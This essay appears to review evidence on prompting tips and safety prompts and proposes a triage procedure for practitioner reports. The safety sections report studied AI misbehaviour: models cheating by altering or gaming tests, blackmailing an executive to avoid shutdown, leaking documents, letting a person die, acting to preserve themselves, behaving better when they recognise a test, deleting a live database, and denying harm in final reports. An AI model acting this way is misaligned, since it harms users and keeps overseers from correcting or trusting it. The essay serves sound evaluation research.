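The clearest explanation for the disagreement comes from *Prompting Science Report 1*, by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points higher with one of these openings on one question, and 63 points higher with the other opening on another question. Across all the questions, GPT-4o performed about equally well with both.

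Differences of about 60 points over 100 repetitions are far too large to be luck. Meincke and colleagues may have enlarged them by setting the temperature to zero, which can turn a model's slight preference for one answer into a near-certainty. Nobody could have predicted from the questions which opening would help.

These reversals can produce sincere anecdotes that contradict each other. The polite opening scored more than 20 points higher on at least ten of the 198 questions, and the commanding opening did so on at least ten others. If a thousand people each tried both openings on one randomly chosen question, about 50 would find a large advantage for politeness and another 50 a large advantage for giving orders. Each of these 100 people could rerun their question a hundred times, get the same result, and grow more confident. They would be right about their own question but wrong to recommend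 the opening to everyone else, and they would discover the mistake only by trying other questions.

Much smaller changes to a prompt can also alter many answers while barely affecting overall accuracy. Salinas and Morstatter found that adding a single space to the end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers, but its accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.4%. A developer who runs one prompt thousands of times a day may still gain a lot from wording that suits that task, but it is a mistake to present such wording as general advice.

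Instructions about formatting had a more consistent effect in the Wharton tests. Removing an instruction on how to format the answer lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share by 12.1 points. The share that each model answered correctly more than half the time hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without enabling them to solve many more problems. Advice to specify a format doesn't generalise easily either. In Salinas and Morstatter's tests, GPT-3.5 was most accurate with no required format, at 79.6%, and fell to 73.2% when it had to answer in CSV, a simple table format.

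### Repeating the whole prompt

Pasting the prompt in twice, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) did in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, is a close relative of re-reading and has done much better than the other tips. It plausibly helps because a language model processes text in order, so it cannot use later words when it processes earlier ones. If a list of possible answers comes before the question, the model first processes the list without the question. When it processes the list again in the second copy, it can use the question from the first.

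Google researchers tested seven models from four companies and told them not to reason first. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Even with their lenient significance threshold, chance alone would produce only three or four improvements and about as many declines. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words.

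The gain was largest on tasks that the researchers designed to show it. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the 25th name in a list of 50, its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller when the question came before the answer options, as the explanation predicts. The benefit also varies between models. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repetition helped a GPT model that was not reasoning, but not Claude Haiku.

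When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the advantage nearly disappeared, with five improvements, one decline and 22 results with no significant difference. They note that models trained to reason often begin by repeating parts of the request anyway. A user who turns on a model's reasoning mode might therefore find that this tip no longer works.

### How a true tip expires

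Step-by-step prompting is the clearest example of a correct tip going out of date, because many models now reason step by step without being asked. In 2022, asking a model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI had trained its o1 models to reason before answering by the end of 2024, and the strongest open-weight models now do so by default. Even some small models, such as Qwen3.5-4B, reason unless the user tells them not to.

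The change had begun before models had separate reasoning modes. In the 2024 replication, GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it, but accuracy was practically the same. GPT-4o often explained its steps unasked, so the instruction mostly made the explanation longer. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect the technique would have helped the older models in the original study, so their null result doesn't show that the claim was wrong in 2022.

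Outdated tips can also do harm. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites work in which adding step-by-step instructions significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on various cognitive psychology tasks. The same guide recommends telling such models to "think hard", based on an anecdote about counting references. ChatGPT-5 gave the wrong number after less than five seconds, but in a new conversation it reasoned for about 400 seconds and got it right. According to the guide, the model itself set the longer reasoning time. This is some evidence that longer reasoning helps, but not that telling a model to "think hard" does.

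Users who want longer reasoning can often change a setting instead of looking for a persuasive phrase. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, let developers set the effort level from "none" to "max". A model update can also make a tip stop working without warning, as happened to the step-by-step instruction on GPT-4 in 2023. If a post recommends a phrase without naming the model and the date, readers can't tell whether the tip still applies.

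### The record of each tip

The table lists the first claim identified for each tip, which may not be the earliest one anybody made.

| Tip | First claim | Test | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer money | Social media post, 2023: better responses | Salinas and Morstatter | GPT-3.5, three Llama 2 models | Helped the smallest model, harmed the largest Llama model |
| | | Belotti and colleagues | 23 models, up to GPT-5.4 | No detectable effect |
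| Appeal to emotion or effort | Li and colleagues, 2023: 115% relative gain | Vaugrante and colleagues | Six models, up to GPT-4o | 1% gain, not significant |
| | | Zhou and Ackerman | Seven recent models | Judges preferred the writing 76.8% of the time |
| Assign an expert role | Reddit guide, 2023 | Vaugrante and colleagues | Six models, up to GPT-4o | 1% gain, not significant |
| | | Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | More depth, less clarity |
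| Ask for steps | Kojima and colleagues, 2022: 36% gain | Vaugrante and colleagues | Six models, up to GPT-4o | No average gain |
| State the question twice | X. Xu and colleagues, 2024: 2.7-point gain | Vaugrante and colleagues | Six models, up to GPT-4o | Helped only the Llama 3 models |
| | | Leviathan and colleagues | Seven models, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Helped in 47 of 70 tests without reasoning |
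| Change the tone | Yin and colleagues, 2024: rudeness often hurts | Cai and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | Small and mostly non-significant differences |
| | | Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Large effects on single questions, little on average |

Researchers chose these six tips because they were popular or already published, so the share that worked doesn't tell us how much prompting advice works in general. Nobody has tested most of the advice that practitioners post. Several of the tips were also first claimed in research papers, so not every failure counts against informal reports. The tests measured accuracy or writing quality, and a phrase that improves neither might still affect whether a model cheats or admits a mistake.

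## Tests of prompts meant to make models behave more safely

A sentence in a prompt may still affect whether a model cheats, misleads its user or causes harm, even if it doesn't change the model's accuracy. Researchers test claims about these effects much as they test tips for improving accuracy, but the results are harder to interpret, partly because cheating is harder to recognise than a wrong answer.

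### Instructions against cheating

In 2025 a developer complained that an AI assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes this complaint and measures how often models do such things. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was cheating, and nobody had to judge from the logs whether a model had cheated.

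All the prompts in the comparison told the model not to modify the tests. The strictest prompt also told it to look for faulty tests and, if it found any, to stop and explain the fault. The table shows how often the models cheated. In the last column, the model could also end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help.

| Tasks | Model | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with a way to ask for help |
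|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Not reported |
| Single functions | o3 | Over 85% | 33% | Not reported |
| Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Large projects | o3 | Not reported | 49% | 12% |
| Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | Much smaller drop than for GPT-5 and o3 |

Zhong and colleagues developed the strict prompt by repeatedly revising it to reduce cheating. Such selection usually exaggerates a benefit, but it can't explain a 91-point drop. On large projects, similar wording helped GPT-5 much less. The drop for Claude was 5 points, which could be chance, since reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 1,600 runs per arm. A developer who tried the strict prompt on small programs and posted it as a cure for cheating would have been right about those programs, but the claim would have been mostly wrong for large projects.

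Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked beyond programming. Their eight settings included a sales agent that could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and a data-entry agent that received an empty file for one of its tasks. Some models invented a summary of the missing article.

When the prompt told the data-entry agent to skip any task it couldn't solve, the rate of such inventions fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. But across the three settings with impossible tasks, giving models a permitted way out greatly reduced cheating only in those from OpenAI and xAI. For the other models, it made no difference or slightly increased cheating. *ImpossibleBench* shows a similar split between OpenAI's models and Claude. Two independent studies therefore support the advice to give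 a model a way out, but mainly for some companies' models.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told the models not to use the specific shortcut available in each setting. This reduced cheating in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already rarely cheated. The instruction nearly eliminated cheating in the sales setting, but that result comes from running one prompt 100 times, so it may not apply to other sales tasks. In the programming settings, the instruction helped only a little. The researchers expect smaller benefits in practice, because developers can't forbid specific shortcuts they haven't anticipated.

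One person ran a much smaller test in a week. In 2025 METR had reported that o3 often raised its scores on research-engineering tasks by exploiting how the tasks were scored. That December, a participant in a project sprint run by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, repeated one of the tasks. The model had to speed up a program that trains another model, without materially changing the result. o3 skipped this work in all ten runs.

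The participant then tried two extra sentences. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model did not help. Adding "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced cheating to three runs in ten. If the warning had no effect, a difference that large would occur in only about one in 300 such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, because three in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

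The participant called the effect "brittle" and said they had no clear explanation for it. The test covered one task, and only one language model, GPT-5, classified runs as cheating or not. The task text given to GPT-5 presumably revealed which runs included the warning. Software that checked whether any training had taken place would have given stronger evidence.

### Instructions against blackmail and other harm

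In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts by models that work as agents, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a retest with 22 models and several versions of the system prompt. One version added the instruction "do not jeopardize human safety". The authors ran each version 100 times, and GPT-4o classified each response as blackmail or not.

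| Model | Blackmail without the instruction | Blackmail with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

A developer who tried the instruction on GPT-4.1 could truthfully report that it prevented most blackmail, while one who tried it on DeepSeek Chat could truthfully report that it did nothing. DeepSeek Chat was the only model for which the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The 100 runs all used the same scenario, so they are weak evidence about other situations.

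The effect also varied between scenarios for a single model. With the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked confidential documents in 12% of runs instead of 54%, and let a trapped executive die in 10% to 13% instead of 91%. Its blackmail rate fell much less. The words "human safety" apply more clearly to a trapped executive than to blackmail over an affair, but they don't obviously apply to a leak either, so the wording can't fully explain the pattern.

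The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the retest, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, committed blackmail in 0% or 1% of runs under every prompt. These models have almost no room to improve, so the scenario can no longer show whether a safety instruction helps them.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested system prompts that stated the chance of an audit, from 0% to 95%, on Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose. Warnings about specific consequences, such as layoffs among the engineers or the shutdown of other copies of the model, had no consistent effect. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but often acted to preserve themselves anyway. The disqualification warning that worked on o3 is therefore weak evidence that threats work in general.

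### An idea from a forum tested with an AI agent

Most practitioners who have an idea for a safer prompt try it a few times and post their impressions. Florian Dietz's 2026 forum post *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* instead describes an experiment that the programming agent Claude Code designed, ran and evaluated with little human involvement.

Dietz's idea was to keep a model permanently unsure whether a situation is real or a test, so that it can't save its bad behaviour for when nobody is checking. The prompt included the statement "your inputs may be modified to test your alignment", along with instructions to report any impulses that conflicted with the model's values and to put transparency above compliance.

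The experiment varied whether the prompt contained Dietz's warning and whether it contained a planted note, supposedly from an earlier session, with bad advice such as steering customers towards the company's own products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each did 50 advisory tasks under all four combinations, for a total of 400 runs. In every run, the model first had to list its three most likely biases. The table covers the runs with a planted note.

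| Model | Outcome | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Clearly identified the problem | 52% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Followed the note | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clearly identified the problem | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Followed the note | 0% | 0% |

The most convincing result is that GPT-4o followed the bad advice in three runs instead of 15. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in 300 such experiments. The improvement in Claude's detection, from 45 runs to 50, is less secure, since chance alone would produce it about one time in 18. Neither model reported a note in the runs without a planted one, so the warning did not simply make them raise false alarms.

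The experiment can't show that uncertainty about being tested caused the improvement, because the warning also contained requests for reports and for transparency over compliance, either of which could have helped by itself. A third version of the prompt, with those requests but no mention of tests, would separate the explanations.

Another weakness was that Claude agents who knew the hypothesis scored all the answers, including Claude's own. This matters more for the scores on how clearly a model identified the problem than for those on whether it followed the note, which is fairly easy to see. Some planted notes were also harder to catch than others. Both models caught openly biased advice nearly every time, but GPT-4o almost always missed advice that looked like good practice, even with the warning.

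Some of the post's conclusions go beyond the data. With the warning, Claude more often wrote in the first person about noticing a "pull" or an "impulse", and the post suggests this reflects a distinct way of processing. But the warning included a request for impulses, so Claude may just have adopted its vocabulary. The post also concludes that the effect was much larger for Claude, although the gain on the post's main measure was three times larger for GPT-4o. Claude wrote nearly all of the post, and a careful human editor would probably have caught the contradiction.

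Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than an ordinary post about a prompt. Dietz published the exact wording, the number of runs, a comparison and a list of limitations, so another researcher could repeat the test with blind marking. The experiment justifies a larger test of the warning, but not yet a recommendation to use it.

### Inoculation prompting

Some prompts reduce bad behaviour only if developers use them during training. Inoculation prompting is the best-known example. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced it at about the same time in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. It works as follows:

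1. A developer has training examples that teach something useful together with something unwanted. For instance, the examples might show a model how to write code, but with solutions that pass only the visible test.
2. The developer adds a sentence to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The answers stay the same.
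3. The developer trains the model on these examples, which changes its weights.
4. The developer removes the sentence before anyone uses the model, then checks whether the unwanted behaviour has gone.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the method works because the added sentence makes the bad answers less surprising. Training changes a model's weights to make the example answers more likely. If the prompt already asks for a shortcut, the model can produce one by following instructions, so there is less pressure for it to learn to take shortcuts in general.

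The simplest experiment used mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompts, the model answered in English when that sentence was removed, but it still often used capitals.

The method matters for alignment because training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained only to write insecure code may also start to lie or give dangerous advice. Tan and colleagues found that one sentence describing the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced this spread for three sets of training examples.

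Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on four unwanted behaviours: shortcuts in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies. With suitable wording, it reduced all four while largely preserving the useful skill. But changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more willing to carry out requests for the unwanted behaviour.

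A user can't test inoculation by typing a similar sentence into a chat, because the chat doesn't change the model's weights. In a chat, the sentence may even encourage the behaviour that training with it would prevent. Wichers and colleagues found that the sentences that best prevented a behaviour after training tended to be those that most encouraged it beforehand. So if a user tells a model that shortcuts are fine, seeing more shortcuts doesn't refute the method, nor does seeing fewer confirm it. Testing the method requires training one copy of the model with the sentence and another without it, then comparing the two with the sentence removed.

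*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation to train production models and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. The paper's experiments confirmed that inoculated models usually pass the standard tests, but the misbehaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the one used in training.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name in 31% of answers when asked for its own. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten trained copies, but the copies gave the name almost every time when the prompt included the inoculation sentence used in training. An unrelated request that began with the same two words as that sentence brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers from some copies and in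 none from others. Training the same model again can therefore give a very different result.

Inoculation worked better when training more closely resembled what AI companies do. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, written either by itself or by another model. When the prompt included the exact sentence used in training, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it had learned from the other model's. After training on its own answers, prompts that only resembled the sentence no longer caused any misalignment.

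Riché and Warncke (2026) questioned how much of the benefit comes from inoculation. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, they repeated seven experiments and added sentences unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, such as a fact about Venus. Some of these sentences also suppressed the behaviour. The model had apparently tied its new habits to the sentence that was always present in training, so removing that sentence, whatever it said, could make the habits less visible. This probably explains only part of the effect, because Wichers and colleagues had found that irrelevant sentences worked much less well than relevant ones. Riché and Warncke could not determine how large a part, and they trained only one copy of the model for each result.

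Later work in 2026 mostly supports the warning about prompts that bring the behaviour back:

- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that uses an invented word in the training prompts. Every prompt containing the word increased misalignment, and often so did a prompt that negated the original instruction.
- *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one in training. This predicted the effect better than the similarity of the wording, so people can't reliably identify the risky prompts by reading them.
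- *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, and reported substantially fewer prompts that unexpectedly triggered the behaviour.

The problem is more severe in some models than in others. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the trivia experiments with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721, consistent with the low rate that Dubiński and colleagues had reported for that model. It then compared ordinary inoculation with a modified version, and the two methods produced 5 misaligned answers in 742 and 6 in 731. Detecting a real difference of that size would take more than 50,000 answers per method.

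### When a model recognises the test

A safety prompt can appear to work because it makes a scenario look more like a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves in runs it recognises as tests, but misbehaves in 10% of other runs. If it recognises half of the runs as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. A safety prompt that raises recognition to 90% would reduce the measured rate to 1%, even though the model would still misbehave in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests.

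The near-perfect scores in the blackmail retest may have this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the scenario a test in all 100 runs under each prompt. *From 8B to Frontier* suggests that the newest Claude and GPT models reason correctly about the ethics of self-preservation, but a commenter replied that the models may just have recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

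Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few, but companies often hide or summarise this reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that recognising the test had made it misbehave less.

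*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* checked more directly whether the models were responding to signs of a test, by telling them that the scenario was an evaluation. This barely changed Claude Opus 4's behaviour, so recognising a test is unlikely to explain why audit warnings deterred it. Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell as much as it had when the model was told an audit was likely, so the audit warning may have worked on it only by suggesting a test. R1's result was between the two.

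Dietz's warning is meant to work partly by telling the model that it may be in a test. It could still make a deployed model safer, provided the model keeps taking the warning seriously after thousands of ordinary conversations. An experiment with 50 short tasks can't show whether it would.

### When only the visible sign disappears

A prompt can also stop the behaviour people count without stopping the one they care about. Every prompt in *ImpossibleBench* told the models not to modify the tests, yet with the looser wording GPT-5 and o3 still cheated in more than 85% of the single-function tasks. Models could obey the instruction and still cheat by writing code that passed a faulty test without solving the problem. A developer who watched only for deleted or altered tests might have reported that the instruction worked.

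Using another model to look for cheating helps, but such monitors miss many cases. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on single functions but only 42% to 65% on large projects. Suppose a model cheats in half of its runs and a monitor catches 88% of the cases, so the reported rate is 44%. If a new prompt made the cheating subtler but no rarer, and the monitor then caught only half the cases, the reported rate would fall to 25%. The *ImpossibleBench* results avoid this problem because any pass counts as cheating, but BlueDot's o3 experiment does not avoid it.

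A model can also stop behaving badly on the standard questions but still do so on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, one fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A researcher who tidies up a reported prompt might remove a seemingly irrelevant detail that triggered the bad answer, fail to reproduce it, and wrongly dismiss the report.

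## A triage procedure for practitioner reports

A team that receives hundreds of reports can't investigate each one thoroughly enough to be sure of keeping every important detail, so it needs a way to decide how much checking each report deserves. Drug regulators have the same problem, and many of their methods suit AI models. But some checks are much easier to do on a model than on a patient, and others are harder.

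### Where the comparison with medicine holds and fails

Practitioner reports share the main weaknesses of adverse drug reaction reports. People report selectively, and the total number of uses is unknown. There is also little follow-up on either drug signals, like those in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, or prompting advice.

The most useful difference is that a tester can repeat a rechallenge as often as needed without harming anyone, provided the model works on copies of files. Reruns are also cheap. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 108 offline replications, at $3.28 each, of 96 publicly reported accidents and attacks involving other agents, such as one in which a programming agent deleted a company's live database.

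Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same weights, so a fault that one user can reproduce will probably affect others who send the same input. But users' inputs and tools vary a great deal. In the replications, differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in how often models caused harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. The split would change with other models and situations, but it suggests that a report that names the model without describing the set-up may leave out the more important information.

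In other respects, reports about AI are harder to verify. A drug stays the same for decades, so Venning could wait 18 years for other doctors to verify the suspicions of 1963. A provider may replace a model within weeks. Wang and colleagues tried older or weaker models on accidents that five current models had failed to repeat, and these repeated 23 of them with no change to the replication. Someone who tested only current models might have concluded that those reports were false.

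Theory also helps less with reports about models than with reports about drugs. Pharmacologists who know that five related drugs damage the liver have good reason to suspect the sixth, but nobody could have predicted which science questions GPT-4o would answer better when ordered to. A doctor can also examine the patient, whereas an outside user usually can't see the system prompt, the server records or the model's full reasoning. Reviewers should therefore give less weight to whether a report about a model sounds plausible and more to whether the behaviour recurs when the prompt is rerun.

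### Seven steps and their origins

The procedure below combines existing methods with a few new proposals. The combination itself is new and untested.

| Step | What to do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Note the model version, date, full prompt, settings, and number of tries and failures | Research guidelines; the count of tries is a new addition |
| 2. Classify | Decide whether the claim concerns existence, rate, effect or cause | New proposal |
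| 3. Look for internal evidence | Apply Venning's criteria, translated for models | Drug safety, adapted |
| 4. Rank | Judge strength, novelty, importance and preventability | British drug regulation |
| 5. Rerun cheaply | Remove and restore the suspected cause, then try paraphrases and a second model | Drug safety and AI research; the number of runs is a new proposal |
| 6. Test formally | Fix the plan in advance and run enough tasks | Standard research practice |
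| 7. Publish | Report the result, even if it is null, with an expiry date | Standard research practice; the expiry date is a new proposal |

### Recording and classifying the claim

Research guidelines already call for most of the details in the first step. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), a study of how AI agents intervene in online forums, concludes that reproducible evaluation requires recording the full configuration behind a result. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) covers whether researchers report the exact model version, the exact prompt, and the variations they tried.

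Public reports usually contain much less. Wang and colleagues found that these reports rarely include the model version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or whatever the agent read just before the harmful action. Eleven of their replications failed at first because a report left out a product detail, such as whether the chat window automatically loads images, which can send private data to an attacker. When they restored the details, eight of the 11 reproduced the harm.

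If the reporter doesn't know the number of tries, the record should list it as "unknown". The record should also include the session log, because the model's own account of the session is a poor substitute. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm.

The next step is to turn the report into a claim that a test could refute. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes exploratory prompting, which means trying new prompts to discover behaviour, from prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to confirm a hypothesis. Most practitioner reports come from exploration. For example, "this phrase makes the model more careful" might become "this phrase reduces the share of sessions in which the model edits a file it hasn't read". If a post makes several claims, each needs its own entry.

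### Looking for evidence inside the report

Venning's six criteria for accepting a case report on its own evidence all have rough equivalents for models.

| Venning's criterion | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Immediate reaction | A long-stable behaviour changes in the first run after the prompt changes |
| Reaction where the drug was applied | The change appears in exactly the part of the answer that the new instruction concerns |
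| Known reaction to a new form | Researchers have documented the same behaviour in a closely related model |
| Return on rechallenge | The behaviour stops when the tester removes the sentence and returns when the tester restores it |
| Known pharmacology | An established mechanism predicts the behaviour |
| Repetition of a rare event | Several people independently log something very unusual, such as Thai characters in English answers |

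Rechallenge deserves the most weight, and known mechanisms deserve less than they do in medicine. CIOMS's *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), written by an international group of drug-safety experts, adds other criteria, including a dose response, where more of the drug produces more of the effect. Prompts can also show a dose response, as in the experiment with audit warnings, where harmful behaviour fell as the stated chance of an audit rose.

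A report that meets none of the criteria may still be right, as seven of Venning's 19 weaker reports were. It needs outside evidence, and its rank determines how soon someone should look for that evidence.

### Ranking with SNIP

British drug regulators have used a scheme called SNIP to rank signals by their *strength*, whether they are *new*, their clinical *importance* and the potential for *prevention*. These factors are still in use. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* lists novelty, strength of evidence, public-health impact and preventability among the criteria for deciding which signals to investigate.

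The four factors correspond roughly to the earlier rule for deciding whether a check is worth doing. Strength indicates how likely the claim is to be true. The other three determine the benefit of finding out, which is small if everybody already knows about the problem, if it does little harm or if nobody can do anything about it. A very low score on any one factor should therefore lower the report's rank, however high the other scores are.

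CIOMS describes a more elaborate method that gives each signal two scores from 1 to 100, one for evidence and one for its effect on public health. The evidence score is the product of the reporting ratio, the quality of the cases and biological plausibility. Some inputs require judgement, so CIOMS recommends varying them to see whether the priority changes. For AI reports, ratings of low, medium and high are probably precise enough. If moving one rating by one level would change the decision, the team should ask the reporter for more information.

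Ranking on several criteria can save a lot of work. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* compared this approach with disproportionality analysis alone, using the World Health Organization's database. The combined ranking produced six signals from 194 initial assessments, or one in 32, while disproportionality analysis had produced 19 from 1,592, or one in 84. But the disproportionality figures came from an earlier period, and some of the signals may be false alarms.

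CIOMS also lists high media attention as a reason to evaluate a signal sooner. A developer may likewise need to answer a viral complaint quickly, but its popularity doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Which action fits which claim

The table lists a proposed action for each combination of claim and severity. For an effect claim, the severity is that of the behaviour the prompt is supposed to prevent.

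| Claim | Minor (poor style, wasted minutes) | Serious (bad work that someone can repair) | Severe (irreversible loss or danger to people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: "it did this" | File it | Read the log and rerun the task | Restrict the model's access now, then rebuild the case |
| Rate: "it does this more often" | File it unless it has a denominator | Compare both versions on the same saved tasks | Return to the old version if possible, and ask the developer for counts |
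| Effect: "this prompt prevents it" | Try it if convenient | Rerun with and without the prompt, then test formally | Test formally and keep all other safeguards meanwhile |
| Cause: "it happens because of this" | File it | Remove and restore the suspected cause, or send the evidence to the developer | Contain the harm first, then look for the cause |

Drug regulators also act early on some signals. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, treats every new report as a potential signal but reviews fatal and serious ones weekly. CIOMS says a potential risk may in selected cases justify warnings and other precautions during the investigation.

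Acting before confirmation makes sense when

*probability the claim is true × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution*

Suppose losing a live database would cost a company $50,000, and giving its programming agent a separate copy to work on would cost $400 and prevent the loss. The company should make the copy if it thinks the chance of a deletion is above 0.8%. One credible log from a similar set-up could easily justify that estimate. The company should also set a date to review the precaution, or it may still be working around a fault years after the developer fixed it.

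An untested report of a remedy can justify adding a safeguard but never removing one. If a post says that a sentence in the prompt stops agents from deleting databases, a company loses little by adding the sentence, but it would be reckless to rely on it and give the agent access to the live database.

### A cheap rerun

For an ordinary effect claim, a reasonable first check is 20 runs with the phrase and 20 without, each in a fresh session. If the results seem to differ, the tester removes and restores the phrase again, then tries three paraphrases and a second model. If only the original wording works, the phrase may be a quirk of one model and not a general technique. If the phrase fails on the second model, it may still be useful, but the claim must name the first model.

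The runs without the phrase should contain neutral text of the same length, because any added text can change a model's answers. Wang and colleagues did this when they tested warnings in situations where models usually caused harm. A note that stated the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other four models. With a neutral note of equal length, harm occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions, so the reduction came from the warning's content.

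A test of whether a reported behaviour exists should use the reporter's own files and settings, and the comparison runs should remove only the suspected cause. Even then, by the rule of three, 15 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 20%. Two people can also rebuild the same report differently. When another company's model independently rebuilt 11 of the accidents, only six of the new versions matched the originals on whether the suspected cause produced the harm.

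### What automated auditing adds

Automated auditing tools make it practical to test for a reported behaviour in dozens of situations. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an "auditor" model simulates the user, files and tools in a conversation with the model under test. A third model scores the transcript. Anthropic says testing one hypothesis takes minutes of hands-on work.

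Petri can also do something close to a withdrawal test. In one scenario, models with routine office jobs at fictional organisations found evidence of wrongdoing, and some reported it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the instruction to act independently reduced the behaviour to its lowest or nearly its lowest level in every model tested. Some models even reported a company for putting sugar in sweets, which suggests they were responding partly to the style of the story, not just the harm. Either fact would be hard to discover from a single alarming transcript.

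Another tool, Bloom, measures how often a specified behaviour occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) recommend using Petri to discover behaviours and Bloom to measure them. Bloom generates many scenarios from a description of the behaviour, runs them, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Its developers tested it on ten models, each instructed to behave oddly in some way. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. It failed to distinguish the model told to promote itself, because the ordinary version promoted itself just as much.

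The results depend on which models do the auditing. For one of the odd behaviours, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but only one when GPT-5 did. A tester using GPT-5 might have dismissed a correct report. Scoring was more reliable, at least with the best judge, Opus 4.1, whose scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

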